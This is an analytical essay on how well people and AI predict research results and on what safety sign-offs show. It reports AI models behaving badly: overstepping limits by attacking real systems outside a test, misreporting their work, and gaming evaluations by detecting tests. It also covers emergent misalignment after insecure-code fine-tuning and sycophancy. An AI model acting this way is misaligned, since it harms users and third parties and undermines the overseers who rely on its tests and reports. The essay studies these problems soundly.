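Researchers more often have to guess which of two methods will do better. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested how well specialists can do this, using pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of tricking a model into answering requests it should refuse. They counted an idea as better if it had outperformed the other on most of the paper's benchmarks.

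Wen and colleagues recruited 25 specialists in language processing, five for each of five topics, and 68% of them had published on their topic. Each specialist judged about nine pairs and spent about nine minutes on each. Wen and colleagues had also trained an AI system for the task, and it judged the same 45 pairs.

| Who predicted | Right (of 45) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five specialists | 22 | 48.9% |
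| Best specialist on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Trained AI system | 29 | 64.4% |

The majority vote did no better than a coin, but 45 pairs is a small sample. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.489 \times 0.511}{45}} \approx 0.075$$

or 7.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 34% to 64%. The specialists could be right 60% of the time in the long run, or they could be worse than a coin. They are almost certainly not right three times in four, at least on pairs like these.

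The AI system's lead of seven pairs, or 15.6 points, is also uncertain. If we treat the two scores as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is about 10 points. A pair-by-pair comparison would be more precise, but it requires knowing how often only one side was right.

The best specialists' 60% is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because Wen and colleagues chose the best specialist on each topic by their scores on these same pairs. If five people each guessed on nine pairs by tossing a coin, the best of them would get 69% right on average. The specialists agreed with one another slightly more often than coin-tossers would, which lowers that figure somewhat, but 60% still doesn't show that any of them could predict results.

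The specialists gave an answer and a reason for each pair but no probability, so the study can't show whether they were overconfident. A specialist who was only 50% confident in each answer would have been perfectly calibrated.

### A surprise from insecure code

Predicting a new behavior is harder than predicting a ranking, because somebody has to think of the behavior first. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misaligned (acting against human values or its developers' intentions) in unrelated situations.

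In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. As one would expect, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. But it also gave harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code. It praised Nazi ideology and said that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's.

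The researchers then varied the training data to find the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce similar behavior, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for insecure code, for example to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues concluded that the intent the answers seemed to reveal mattered, as well as their content. These comparisons are good evidence about which part of the training data caused the behavior, but the researchers still call the underlying cause an open question.

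Trials on small models work well for predicting loss, but one would have been falsely reassuring about training on insecure code. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* reports almost no misalignment in GPT-4o-mini after this training, and more in the newer GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o. However, other researchers later found the effect in much smaller models by training them on bad medical advice and similar data.

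### What researchers expected

Before publishing, the team showed researchers who did not know the results a long list of possible findings, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real findings as highly surprising, especially the praise for Hitler and the hostility to humans. Owain Evans, who supervised the project, calls this "a little survey" in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* and says he isn't aware of any theory that had predicted the effect.

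A survey this small can't show what share of the field would have been surprised. Respondents also rated their surprise rather than giving probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score from their answers. Most items on a long list of possible results should look unlikely, since most of them won't happen, so it is more informative to compare ratings of the real findings with ratings of the invented ones. If respondents found both equally surprising, they could not tell which results training would produce, and if they found the real ones more surprising, their ideas about training misled them.

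When the results came out, some people on social media said they were obvious. This may be hindsight bias, in which people who know how something turned out overestimate how likely they would have thought it beforehand. Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist who worked on the calibration research described earlier, demonstrated the bias in 1975 using an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who had read that a particular outcome occurred rated it as more probable than people who had not, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they didn't know.

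Hindsight bias can prevent practitioners from learning from their mistakes. Kahneman and Klein's second condition for skilled intuition is quick, clear feedback, but feedback is useful only to people who remember what they expected. An engineer who is surprised by how a fine-tuned model behaves, but a week later believes they predicted it, has no reason to be less confident in their next prediction.

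People who call a result unsurprising are not always misremembering what they expected. In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published for the insecure-code article, one referee found the result "very surprising". Another wrote in the first round that the article studied "an unexpected generalisation effect", and in the second that the result "isn't surprising". This referee knew the result both times, so the change is not a clean case of hindsight bias. The referee's reason was that earlier work had found a single direction in models' internal activity that controls whether they refuse requests, so a narrow dataset could plausibly switch refusal off everywhere.

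The researchers replied that this would explain a different result. A model that has lost its ability to refuse will comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model typically kept refusing such requests, but volunteered harmful advice to people who had asked innocent questions. The earlier finding is therefore consistent with fine-tuning having wide effects, but nobody could have derived these particular effects from it. A written forecast from before February 2025, when the first version of the article appeared, would be much better evidence that somebody had expected them.

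Hindsight can influence how researchers correct forecasts, even ones written down in advance. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), researchers forecast how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would fail in real use and registered the forecasts before the model's release. They filed improved forecasts later, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After looking, they found a programming error in some of the forecasts and discovered that someone had copied an earlier model's failure rate as 74 per 100,000 responses instead of 267.7. They published only the corrected analysis. The corrections may be proper, but people may look harder for errors in forecasts that turned out badly. Because the original forecasts are public, outsiders can check what changed.

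### How large the effect is

Researchers disagree about how strong emergent misalignment is and what it shows. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) points out that the 20% figure comes from eight questions the original researchers selected, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions they had preregistered. A referee objected that the rate on the 48 questions was about 3% or less for every model except GPT-4o. The original researchers responded with results for GPT-4.1, which were much higher.

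Nadaf also repeated the comparison between insecure code and the same code written for a class, using a model with 14 billion parameters. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time after training on the insecure code and 4.5–8.0% after training on the classroom version. The result that best supports the explanation from intent therefore did not replicate in this model.

Another team fine-tuned GPT-4o on the original data and asked what it would do as ruler of the world. The model answered that it would make kindness and understanding mandatory. Their paper, *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, proposes that the fine-tuning removed a filter rather than giving the model bad values. The kind answer is weak evidence either way, because the original fine-tuned model also gave harmless answers most of the time.

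The basic effect seems to be real. Other groups have produced it, at rates of up to 40%, by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Its size depends on the model, the data and the questions, so someone who correctly predicted "some misalignment outside coding" could still have been wrong about the amount by a factor of ten.

### Predicting it after the fact

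Once researchers knew about the effect, they found ways to predict parts of it. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran the training data and a set of test questions through a model before fine-tuning it, and compared the model's internal activity on the two. The closer a question's activity was to that of the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between this distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73.

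That correlation is for averages over groups of up to 20 questions, in the layer where the method worked best, so predictions for single questions would be less accurate. The method also starts from datasets already known to cause misalignment. It can help a team predict which questions will bring out the harm, but it wouldn't have helped anyone in 2024 predict that insecure code would cause any. Li and colleagues are right that the effect is partly predictable, but their finding doesn't show that anyone expected it beforehand.

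Researchers also disagree about the mechanism behind emergent misalignment. Nadaf found a set of directions in the 14-billion-parameter model that seemed to represent what kind of character was speaking. Blocking them during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior. Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of character, because models told to play an evil character show no link between harmfulness and distance from the training data.

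The effect has surprised practitioners even since it became famous. Anthropic trained some models to answer every request, including dangerous ones, to measure their capabilities. According to Evans, these models turned out to be somewhat malicious, which the company had not intended, and people there were using them without realizing they were malicious. These people were specialists working with their own company's models, although one case can't show how often such surprises occur.

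### AI forecasts of misalignment

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to test how well AI forecasters predict the effects of fine-tuning. Each of its more than 5,000 questions names a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a type of failure, such as deception or flattery. The forecaster estimates the probability that training on the data will make the failure clearly more common. To get the answers, the researchers fine-tuned the models and gave each one 200 multiple-choice questions per failure, with one bad option in each. The test used the five strongest models, and datasets the forecasters had not seen. The failure became more common in about 22% of cases.

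The main score is AUROC (the same measure as the AUC used for the pneumonia models). It measures how well a forecaster ranks cases where the failure emerged above cases where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5.

| AI forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model about to be fine-tuned | 0.45 |
| Leading models, simply asked | 0.48–0.65 |
| Open model trained on past outcomes | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the structured forecaster's four signals | 0.79 |
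| Structured forecaster | 0.80 |

The structured forecaster breaks the question into parts:

1. An AI auditor samples between 100 and 200 of the 1,000 training examples and reports any harmful patterns.
2. An AI reader uses the report to score how consistently the data push toward the failure in question.
3. The reader does the same for every other failure, and the highest of these scores measures how strongly the data push toward bad behavior in general.
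4. The researchers look up how often the failure emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs, and test how often the model already shows it.
5. Logistic regression, fitted to past cases, combines the four numbers into a probability.

The insecure-code experiment mainly showed that data that is bad in one way can make a model bad in many ways. This finding surprised researchers in 2025, but a year later it had become the most useful input to a forecast, since the regression relies mostly on the general score from step 3.

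When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same four numbers, it ranked cases almost as well as the structured forecaster, but its probabilities were poor. Its Brier score was 0.206, compared with 0.134 for the structured forecaster. Answering every question with the base rate of 22% would have scored about 0.172, better than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

An AUROC of 0.80 is useful but far from reliable. On a test set with equal numbers of both outcomes, the structured forecaster was right 69.7% of the time. Suppose a company screens 100 planned fine-tuning runs, 22 of which would cause a failure, and the forecaster is equally accurate on runs that would cause a failure and runs that wouldn't. It would flag about 15 of the 22 and raise about 24 false alarms.

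The benchmark also covers only 16 failures that people had already named, and multiple-choice answers only roughly indicate what a model does in conversation. When Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from real training data, the resulting models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit was unclear in longer conversations.

No people made forecasts on this benchmark, so the low scores of leading models don't show that engineers would do badly. The structured forecaster's success also doesn't show that engineers understand fine-tuning better than before.

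### AI forecasts of experiments

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models forecast the effect of a code change on a score. Three models proposed changes to working solutions for eight old machine-learning competitions, such as adding a second model and averaging the two sets of predictions. Five models, including those three, saw the current code, its score and the proposed change, and forecast the new score. The researchers compared 269 forecasts from each model with the actual scores.

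The best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, had an $R^2$ of 0.49, which means its forecasts accounted for about half of the variation in the real changes. It got the direction of change right 82% of the time. The weakest, Kimi K3, had an $R^2$ of 0.13 and got the direction right 69% of the time. Accuracy also varied by task. Opus 5.5 had an $R^2$ of 0.94 for detecting toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds.

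Bansal and colleagues report that every model underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had forecast about 1.2 on average, a slope of 0.61. However, any forecaster with imperfect information will seem to underestimate if we pick out the cases that turned out to be extreme. This is the same problem with noise that Erev, Wallsten and Budescu found in studies of overconfidence. A person deciding which experiment to run knows the forecast and not the outcome, so the slope in the other direction matters more:

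$$\frac{R^2}{0.61} = \frac{0.49}{0.61} \approx 0.80$$

When Opus 5.5 forecast an improvement of one standard deviation, the actual improvement averaged about 0.8 standard deviations, so its forecasts were slightly too large. For the other four models, the corresponding averages were between 0.6 and 0.75.

The 82% may also be higher than a working team could expect. In half of the cases, the researchers asked for changes meant to worsen the score, so that the outcomes would vary more. An engineer's list contains only changes that somebody thinks will help, and the harmful ones among them are probably harder to spot.

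Bansal and colleagues did not test people either, so comparing their 82% with the specialists' 48.9% does not show whether AI predicts better than people. Choosing between two published methods is also a different task from judging one edit to a competition entry. Of the three studies, only Wen and colleagues' had people and an AI system judge the same cases.

That AI system scored as it did because of training. It was a version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs with known winners and connected to a paper search. It got 77% right on the full set of 1,585 pairs, while GPT-4.1 without the training got about 52%. The second figure may understate the untrained model's ability, because the researchers asked about each pair twice, with the order of the ideas swapped, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Random guessing would have scored 25%. No human specialist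 has read 6,000 pairs of ideas and learned the result of each, and the specialists might also improve if they did.

### Why failed predictions overstate ignorance

Researchers rarely compare a promising method with one known to be hopeless, so the pairs of methods in published papers leave out most of what specialists could predict easily. Wen and colleagues also describe their 45 pairs as a challenging subset. The AI system scored 64% on these pairs and 77% on the full set, so the specialists might well have done better on the rest.

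The same applies to the insecure-code experiment. Almost any engineer would have predicted its first result, that a model trained to write insecure code would write insecure code, but nobody surveyed engineers about that. To measure how well engineers understand training, researchers would have to sample at random from all of a team's training runs, much as Gigerenzer and colleagues proposed sampling quiz questions, and ask for forecasts of ordinary results as well as strange ones.

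This is a strong objection to treating 48.9% as a measure of what specialists know. It works less well for the survey, because people who know that a question is open should not be very surprised by either answer, and the researchers surveyed rated the real findings as highly surprising. But one finding can't show that they were overconfident. Someone who gives each of 20 unlikely results a 5% chance should expect about one to happen, and the team ran the survey on a result that had already surprised them.

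People can also make progress without predicting well, if they can see each result before choosing the next experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave 24 experts and 20 AI models a set of eight AI development problems. They proposed experiments, a separate AI agent ran them, and they used the results to decide what to try next. The experts had to get far beyond a simple starting solution for a problem to qualify for the benchmark. Opus 5.5 did better still, needing less than half as much computing time as the best expert attempts to reach a comparable score. (The estimate is 2.3 times less, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37.)

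Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems for their quick feedback and easily checked results. An engineer trying to lower a loss has the same advantage, because every run measures the loss. No such measurement showed the harm from the insecure-code training, and the researchers found it only because they asked a coding model about something other than code.

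## What a safety sign-off claims and how much understanding it needs

A safety sign-off is the decision by a named person or body that a model is safe enough to release or use. Reviewers usually make it with a launch date already set, using test results and the engineers' account of why the model behaves as it does. They don't have a record of how the model behaves with real users, which is what they most need. A reviewer who approves a model therefore accepts the risk that its users will discover a harm the tests missed.

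The evidence that people overrate their understanding suggests an argument for trusting sign-offs less than the people who give them do:

1. A sign-off is a claim about how a model will behave in use after release.
2. Tests cover only some of the conditions the model will meet in use.
3. To get from good test results to good behavior in use, a reviewer needs a belief about *why* the model behaved well in the tests.
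4. People often hold such beliefs with too much confidence.
5. So anyone relying on a sign-off should treat it as weaker evidence of safety than the reviewer's confidence suggests.

Not all of these steps hold in every case.

### What the person signing claims

Some sign-offs make claims only about the past. A reviewer at a bank, for example, may sign a form stating only that a model passed every test on the bank's list. That statement stays true even if the model insults a customer the next day. But the bank presumably chose those tests because it thought they were relevant to how the model would treat customers, and the managers who read the form will take it as evidence of that treatment.

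Other sign-offs cover a model together with its safeguards. A company can reasonably release a model it doesn't fully trust if other software blocks dangerous actions, or if staff can withdraw the model before it does much damage. The reviewers then need to understand the safeguards more than the model. How much they need to understand also depends on the harm the model could do. They need almost no explanation of how a tool suggests file names, because the worst it can do is suggest a bad one. They need much more for an agent that can make payments, because the money may be impossible to recover.

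### What 10,000 clean tests show

Suppose a team puts a chatbot through 10,000 test conversations and it does nothing harmful in any of them. If the chatbot fails at a rate $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. With 95% confidence, the team can rule out any rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate it can't rule out is given by

$$(1-p)^{10{,}000} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{10{,}000} = 0.03\%$$

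At a million uses a day, a rate of 0.03% means 300 failures a day. The test result is also consistent with zero failures. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the team would need about three million clean tests.

Even the figure of 300 assumes that the AI judge reading the conversations detects every harmful one. If it misses half, the limit doubles to 600 a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the team wrote 100 situations and produced 100 variations of each, and the chatbot treats all variations of a situation alike, the team has only 100 independent tests. The limit is then about 3%, or 30,000 failures a day.

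The assumption that matters most is that the tests resemble use. Suppose 1% of uses are of a kind that the team never tested, such as conversations that go on for hours. The failure rate in use is then

$$p_{\text{use}} = 0.99\,p_{\text{tested}} + 0.01\,p_{\text{untested}}$$

The tests limit $p_{\text{tested}}$ to 0.03% but put no limit on $p_{\text{untested}}$. If the chatbot failed in every long conversation, there would be up to 10,300 failures a day, nearly all of them in the untested 1%. Nobody would expect the chatbot to do that badly, but this expectation comes from a belief about the chatbot, not from the tests. The belief is perhaps that the chatbot refuses harmful requests because it recognizes them, and that the length of the conversation makes no difference.

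A test of this size can miss real failures if they are rare. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases where its Claude models had broken into real outside systems, and found three incidents. If each incident took up one transcript, someone who read a random 10,000 would have had an 80% chance of finding none. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search also missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, many of them from other kinds of work, and found nothing else as serious.

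### Medicines without a known mechanism

Doctors prescribe medicines that nobody fully understands. The United States approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers still debate how it works. Regulators require trials showing that patients who take a medicine do better than patients who don't, but they don't require a known mechanism. If that standard is enough for a drug that millions of people take, it should arguably be enough for a chatbot.

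This objection is right about mechanism. If the 10,000 tests were a random sample of the chatbot's real uses, and someone checked each one properly, the team would need no theory of the chatbot. The limit of 0.03% would follow from the sampling, just as a pollster can estimate how people will vote without knowing why. The team needs a belief about why the model behaved well only if the tests differ from real use in a way that might matter.

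Drug trials are imperfect samples too. They often leave out pregnant women and people with several illnesses, and they are usually too small to reveal rare side effects. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale for five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. To catch what trials miss, regulators monitor patients after a drug is approved, and AI companies can monitor their users' conversations too.

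But companies keep changing their models, unlike a pill, which stays the same, so a trial of one version is only indirect evidence about the next. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, in about a year.

Patients can also feel better because they know they are getting treatment. Researchers control for this by giving some of them a dummy pill and not telling anyone who got which. This works because patients usually can't tell the pills apart, and because their kidneys work the same way whether or not a trial is under way. A language model, however, may detect from the test's content that it is being tested.

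### Models that recognize tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models before release. Its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that several of the properties that let people keep track of AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than the team had expected.

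AISI found that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as often as American models.

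In the worst case, a model behaves well whenever it classifies a run as a possible test and shows its ordinary behavior only in the other 4% of runs. Of 10,000 tests without a failure, only 400 would then be evidence of how the model behaves in use. The upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 0.03% to about 0.75%, or up to about 7,500 failures a day at a million uses a day.

The worst case is probably far from the truth, because a model can wonder whether it is in a test and then do what it would have done anyway. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to measure how often such thoughts make a difference, in the system card for Mythos 5.2, its report on the model and its safety tests. In 43% of the audit transcripts, an AI judge linked signs of test awareness inside the model to a concrete choice the model made, compared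 with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema objects, Anthropic gives little idea of whether test awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. The judge also relied on tools that read a model's internal activity, and in the experiments by Karvonen and colleagues such tools almost never identified what had caused an ordinary behavior.

A more direct approach is to change what the model knows about the test and see whether its behavior changes. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Claude models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% after peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This is a proper counterfactual test, but it took only a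 couple of days and used a single artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

OpenAI's results point the other way. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models handled these worse in safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one. Correct and incorrect statements of the purpose moved the success rate in opposite directions. So a model can fail a test because it has misunderstood what the testers want, and a reviewer can't assume that recognizing a test always makes a model look safer than it is.

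A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. In July 2026, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the task and affected real people and organizations. In one case it tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the test, through software they worked on. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A reviewer who accepted the model's mistaken belief as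 the full explanation would probably be wrong.

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in testing. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason is better training or greater awareness of being tested. Better training should also help in real use, but better behavior that depends on recognizing a test may disappear after release. A reviewer of models like these therefore needs a belief about why the test went well, even though specialists disagree about the reason.

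### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI's reviewers had good test results, but a few of their colleagues felt uneasy. The company described what happened next in two posts, so this sign-off is unusually well documented, though only from the company's side.

The release was an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI began rolling it out on April 24 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

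The update had been through OpenAI's usual review, which had several parts:

- Standard tests measured skills such as math and coding, along with general usefulness and personality.
- Safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users trying to get the model to do direct harm. OpenAI also had tests for deception and for made-up facts, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch.
- Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, in sessions that OpenAI, like many practitioners, calls "vibe checks".
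- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it.

The standard tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version of GPT-4o. Some expert testers worried about its tone and style, and some thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while but had no release test for it.

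So the company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a few people's impressions. It released the update, mainly because the users who had tried it liked it. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

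OpenAI's explanation for GPT‑4o's sycophancy changed within days. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the second, it described several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them rewarded the model in training for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and added that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. Willison (2025), a blogger who had called the first post "relatively thin", welcomed the second and compared it to a good engineering report on a system failure.

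The second explanation is more specific and quite plausible, and OpenAI appropriately called it an "early assessment". But neither post describes an experiment that tested it. With three suspected changes, engineers could train eight versions of the model, one for each combination, including one with no changes. Removing the changes one at a time would take fewer training runs but could mislead them. If the model became sycophantic only when all three changes were present, removing any one would prevent the sycophancy, so engineers who each removed a different change could each conclude that theirs was the sole cause.

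This case also complicates the comparison with medicines. The A/B test sampled real users, just as the objection recommends, and it still failed, because it measured whether people liked the answers. The training had rewarded thumbs-up ratings, and the A/B test then judged the model partly by thumbs-up ratings, so whatever made the model sycophantic would also have improved its score. (Researchers who asked patients only whether they enjoyed a pill would give morphine excellent marks.)

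A test for sycophancy might well have been enough for the reviewers to avoid this mistake, even without knowing the mechanism. But someone has to think of the right test, and an engineer who understood what rewarding thumbs-up ratings tends to produce would have had a reason to ask for that one. For a sign-off, knowing what behavior the training is likely to cause can therefore be more useful than knowing which weights produce it.

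OpenAI concluded that it should have listened to the testers who felt something was off. That may be right, but anyone would conclude the same after a bad outcome. To know how much weight such a feeling deserves, the company would need to count how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out fine. Their unease was a very good warning if they had felt it only about this update, but of little use to a reviewer if they feel it about every second one.

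### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI made the opposite decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October 2026. On September 28 it confirmed that it would not release the model, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a Wall Street Journal article, Zeff (2026) draws on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, to explain the decision. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it did worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

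The tests in 2026 measured two problems, whereas in 2025 the results had been good and the doubts vague. One of the problems was deception, which OpenAI had mostly tracked in the spring of 2025 without letting it stop a launch. The company's standards had probably become stricter, but two decisions aren't enough to show that its reviewers had become better judges. The later decision was also easier, because stopping a launch takes less courage when the test results are bad.

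Refusing to release a model also takes less understanding than releasing it. Reviewers who approve a model must believe that its good behavior will continue under conditions nobody tested. If they have repeatedly watched it mislead users, they know it can do so even if they don't know why. They could still overestimate how often it would happen in use, since the six models that Hsu and Arnesen studied did better in use than in tests. If that was also true of GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI gave up a model that was safer than its tests suggested. This will be hard to find out, because nobody sees how a shelved model would have behaved in public, so reviewers get less feedback on their refusals than on their approvals.

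### How much to discount a sign-off

The case for discounting reviewers' confidence depends on their being overconfident. Practitioners with interpretability tools have misread plots they felt sure about, specialists have accepted mechanisms that failed later tests, and the insecure-code result surprised researchers. But nobody seems to have measured whether the people who approve models are overconfident. Their job is to look for trouble, which may make them more careful than the practitioners in those experiments. Some may even be underconfident, and a discount would make their confidence less accurate.

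Discounting a reviewer's confidence doesn't have to change the decision. Suppose a reviewer is 99% sure that a model won't leak customers' private data, but the company knows that only 90% of the claims this reviewer made with 99% confidence have turned out to be true. The chance of a leak is then 10% instead of 1%. If a leak would cost $5 million, the expected loss rises from $50,000 to $500,000. The company should still go ahead with a release that would earn it $2 million, but not with one that would earn $300,000. If the worst leak would cost only $1,000, it hardly matters whether the chance is 1% or 10%.

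A discount matters most for the most confident claims. Lowering confidence from 60% to 51% raises the chance of failure from 40% to 49%, or about 1.2 times, whereas lowering it from 99% to 90% raises the chance of failure tenfold, from 1% to 10%. High-stakes releases tend to depend on claims made with high confidence, because a 60% chance of safety wouldn't be enough to approve a potentially dangerous model.

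The discount applied to a sign-off's stated confidence should depend on the claim. It can be small for predictions about ordinary requests, which a reviewer can easily check, but should be large for predictions about behavior that no earlier model has shown. A uniform discount would penalize careful reviewers along with careless ones, and reviewers who knew about it could claim to be surer than they are.

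### What the rules ask reviewers to understand

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and notice when it behaves unexpectedly. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly and override or stop it, and they must stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

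Article 14 does not require anyone to know the mechanism. Someone who can predict where the system will fail and knows which inputs drive its output could satisfy most of it. The article also concerns people who watch a system in use, who may not be the people who approve its release. It does not apply to anyone yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed it (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The new date is December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

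AI companies also set rules for themselves. After the sycophancy release, OpenAI promised to treat deception, made-up facts, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence against the model is people's impressions. For its most advanced models, it also checks whether a release could help cause severe harm, such as through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Reviewers need to know what a model does and could do to apply these rules, but they don't need to know why it behaves that way.

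Anthropic's approach requires more explanation of why models behave as they do. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes documents that argue for the safety of its models claim by claim. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, makes eight main claims about the danger of misaligned models in high-stakes settings. None is about the mechanism inside a model, but several depend on why the models behave well. One of these is that severe, undetected misalignment that isn't limited to particular contexts is "very unlikely". Anthropic bases this claim on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, the way it trained these models, and its alignment tests.

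Anthropic thinks each of these four lines of evidence, taken separately, makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The overall claim can reasonably be stronger if the four are independent. Suppose a reviewer starts at even odds, and each line of evidence favors safety by three to one. Four independent lines bring the odds to 81 to one, which leaves about a 1% chance of misalignment. But if all four depend on the same assumption, such as that a misaligned model would have shown some sign of it by now, together they may be little stronger than a single line, which would leave a 25% chance.

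Test recognition could undermine that assumption. Anthropic lists it among the report's limitations and says it "may be more prevalent than we believe". Less than four months after the report, AISI published its figure of 96% for the later Mythos 5.2. Anthropic also relies on safeguards in case the claim is wrong, but it considers them only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from this kind of misalignment. Much of the argument therefore depends on Anthropic being right about why its models behave well.

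## Internal review that does not rely on the feeling of understanding

A review can make everyone involved more confident without giving them any new information. In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) call this "probative blindness" and find it in both past accidents and everyday safety work.

Suppose nine in ten of the models that reach a release committee are safe, and the committee approves 98% of the safe ones and 96% of the unsafe ones. After an approval, the odds that the model is safe are

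$$\frac{9}{1} \times \frac{0.98}{0.96} \approx 9.2 \text{ to } 1$$

The chance that the model is safe has risen from 90% to 90.2%, though the committee members probably feel much more reassured than that. If the committee approved only 20% of unsafe models, an approval would raise the chance to about 98%. The value of a review step therefore depends on how often it would reject an unsafe model.

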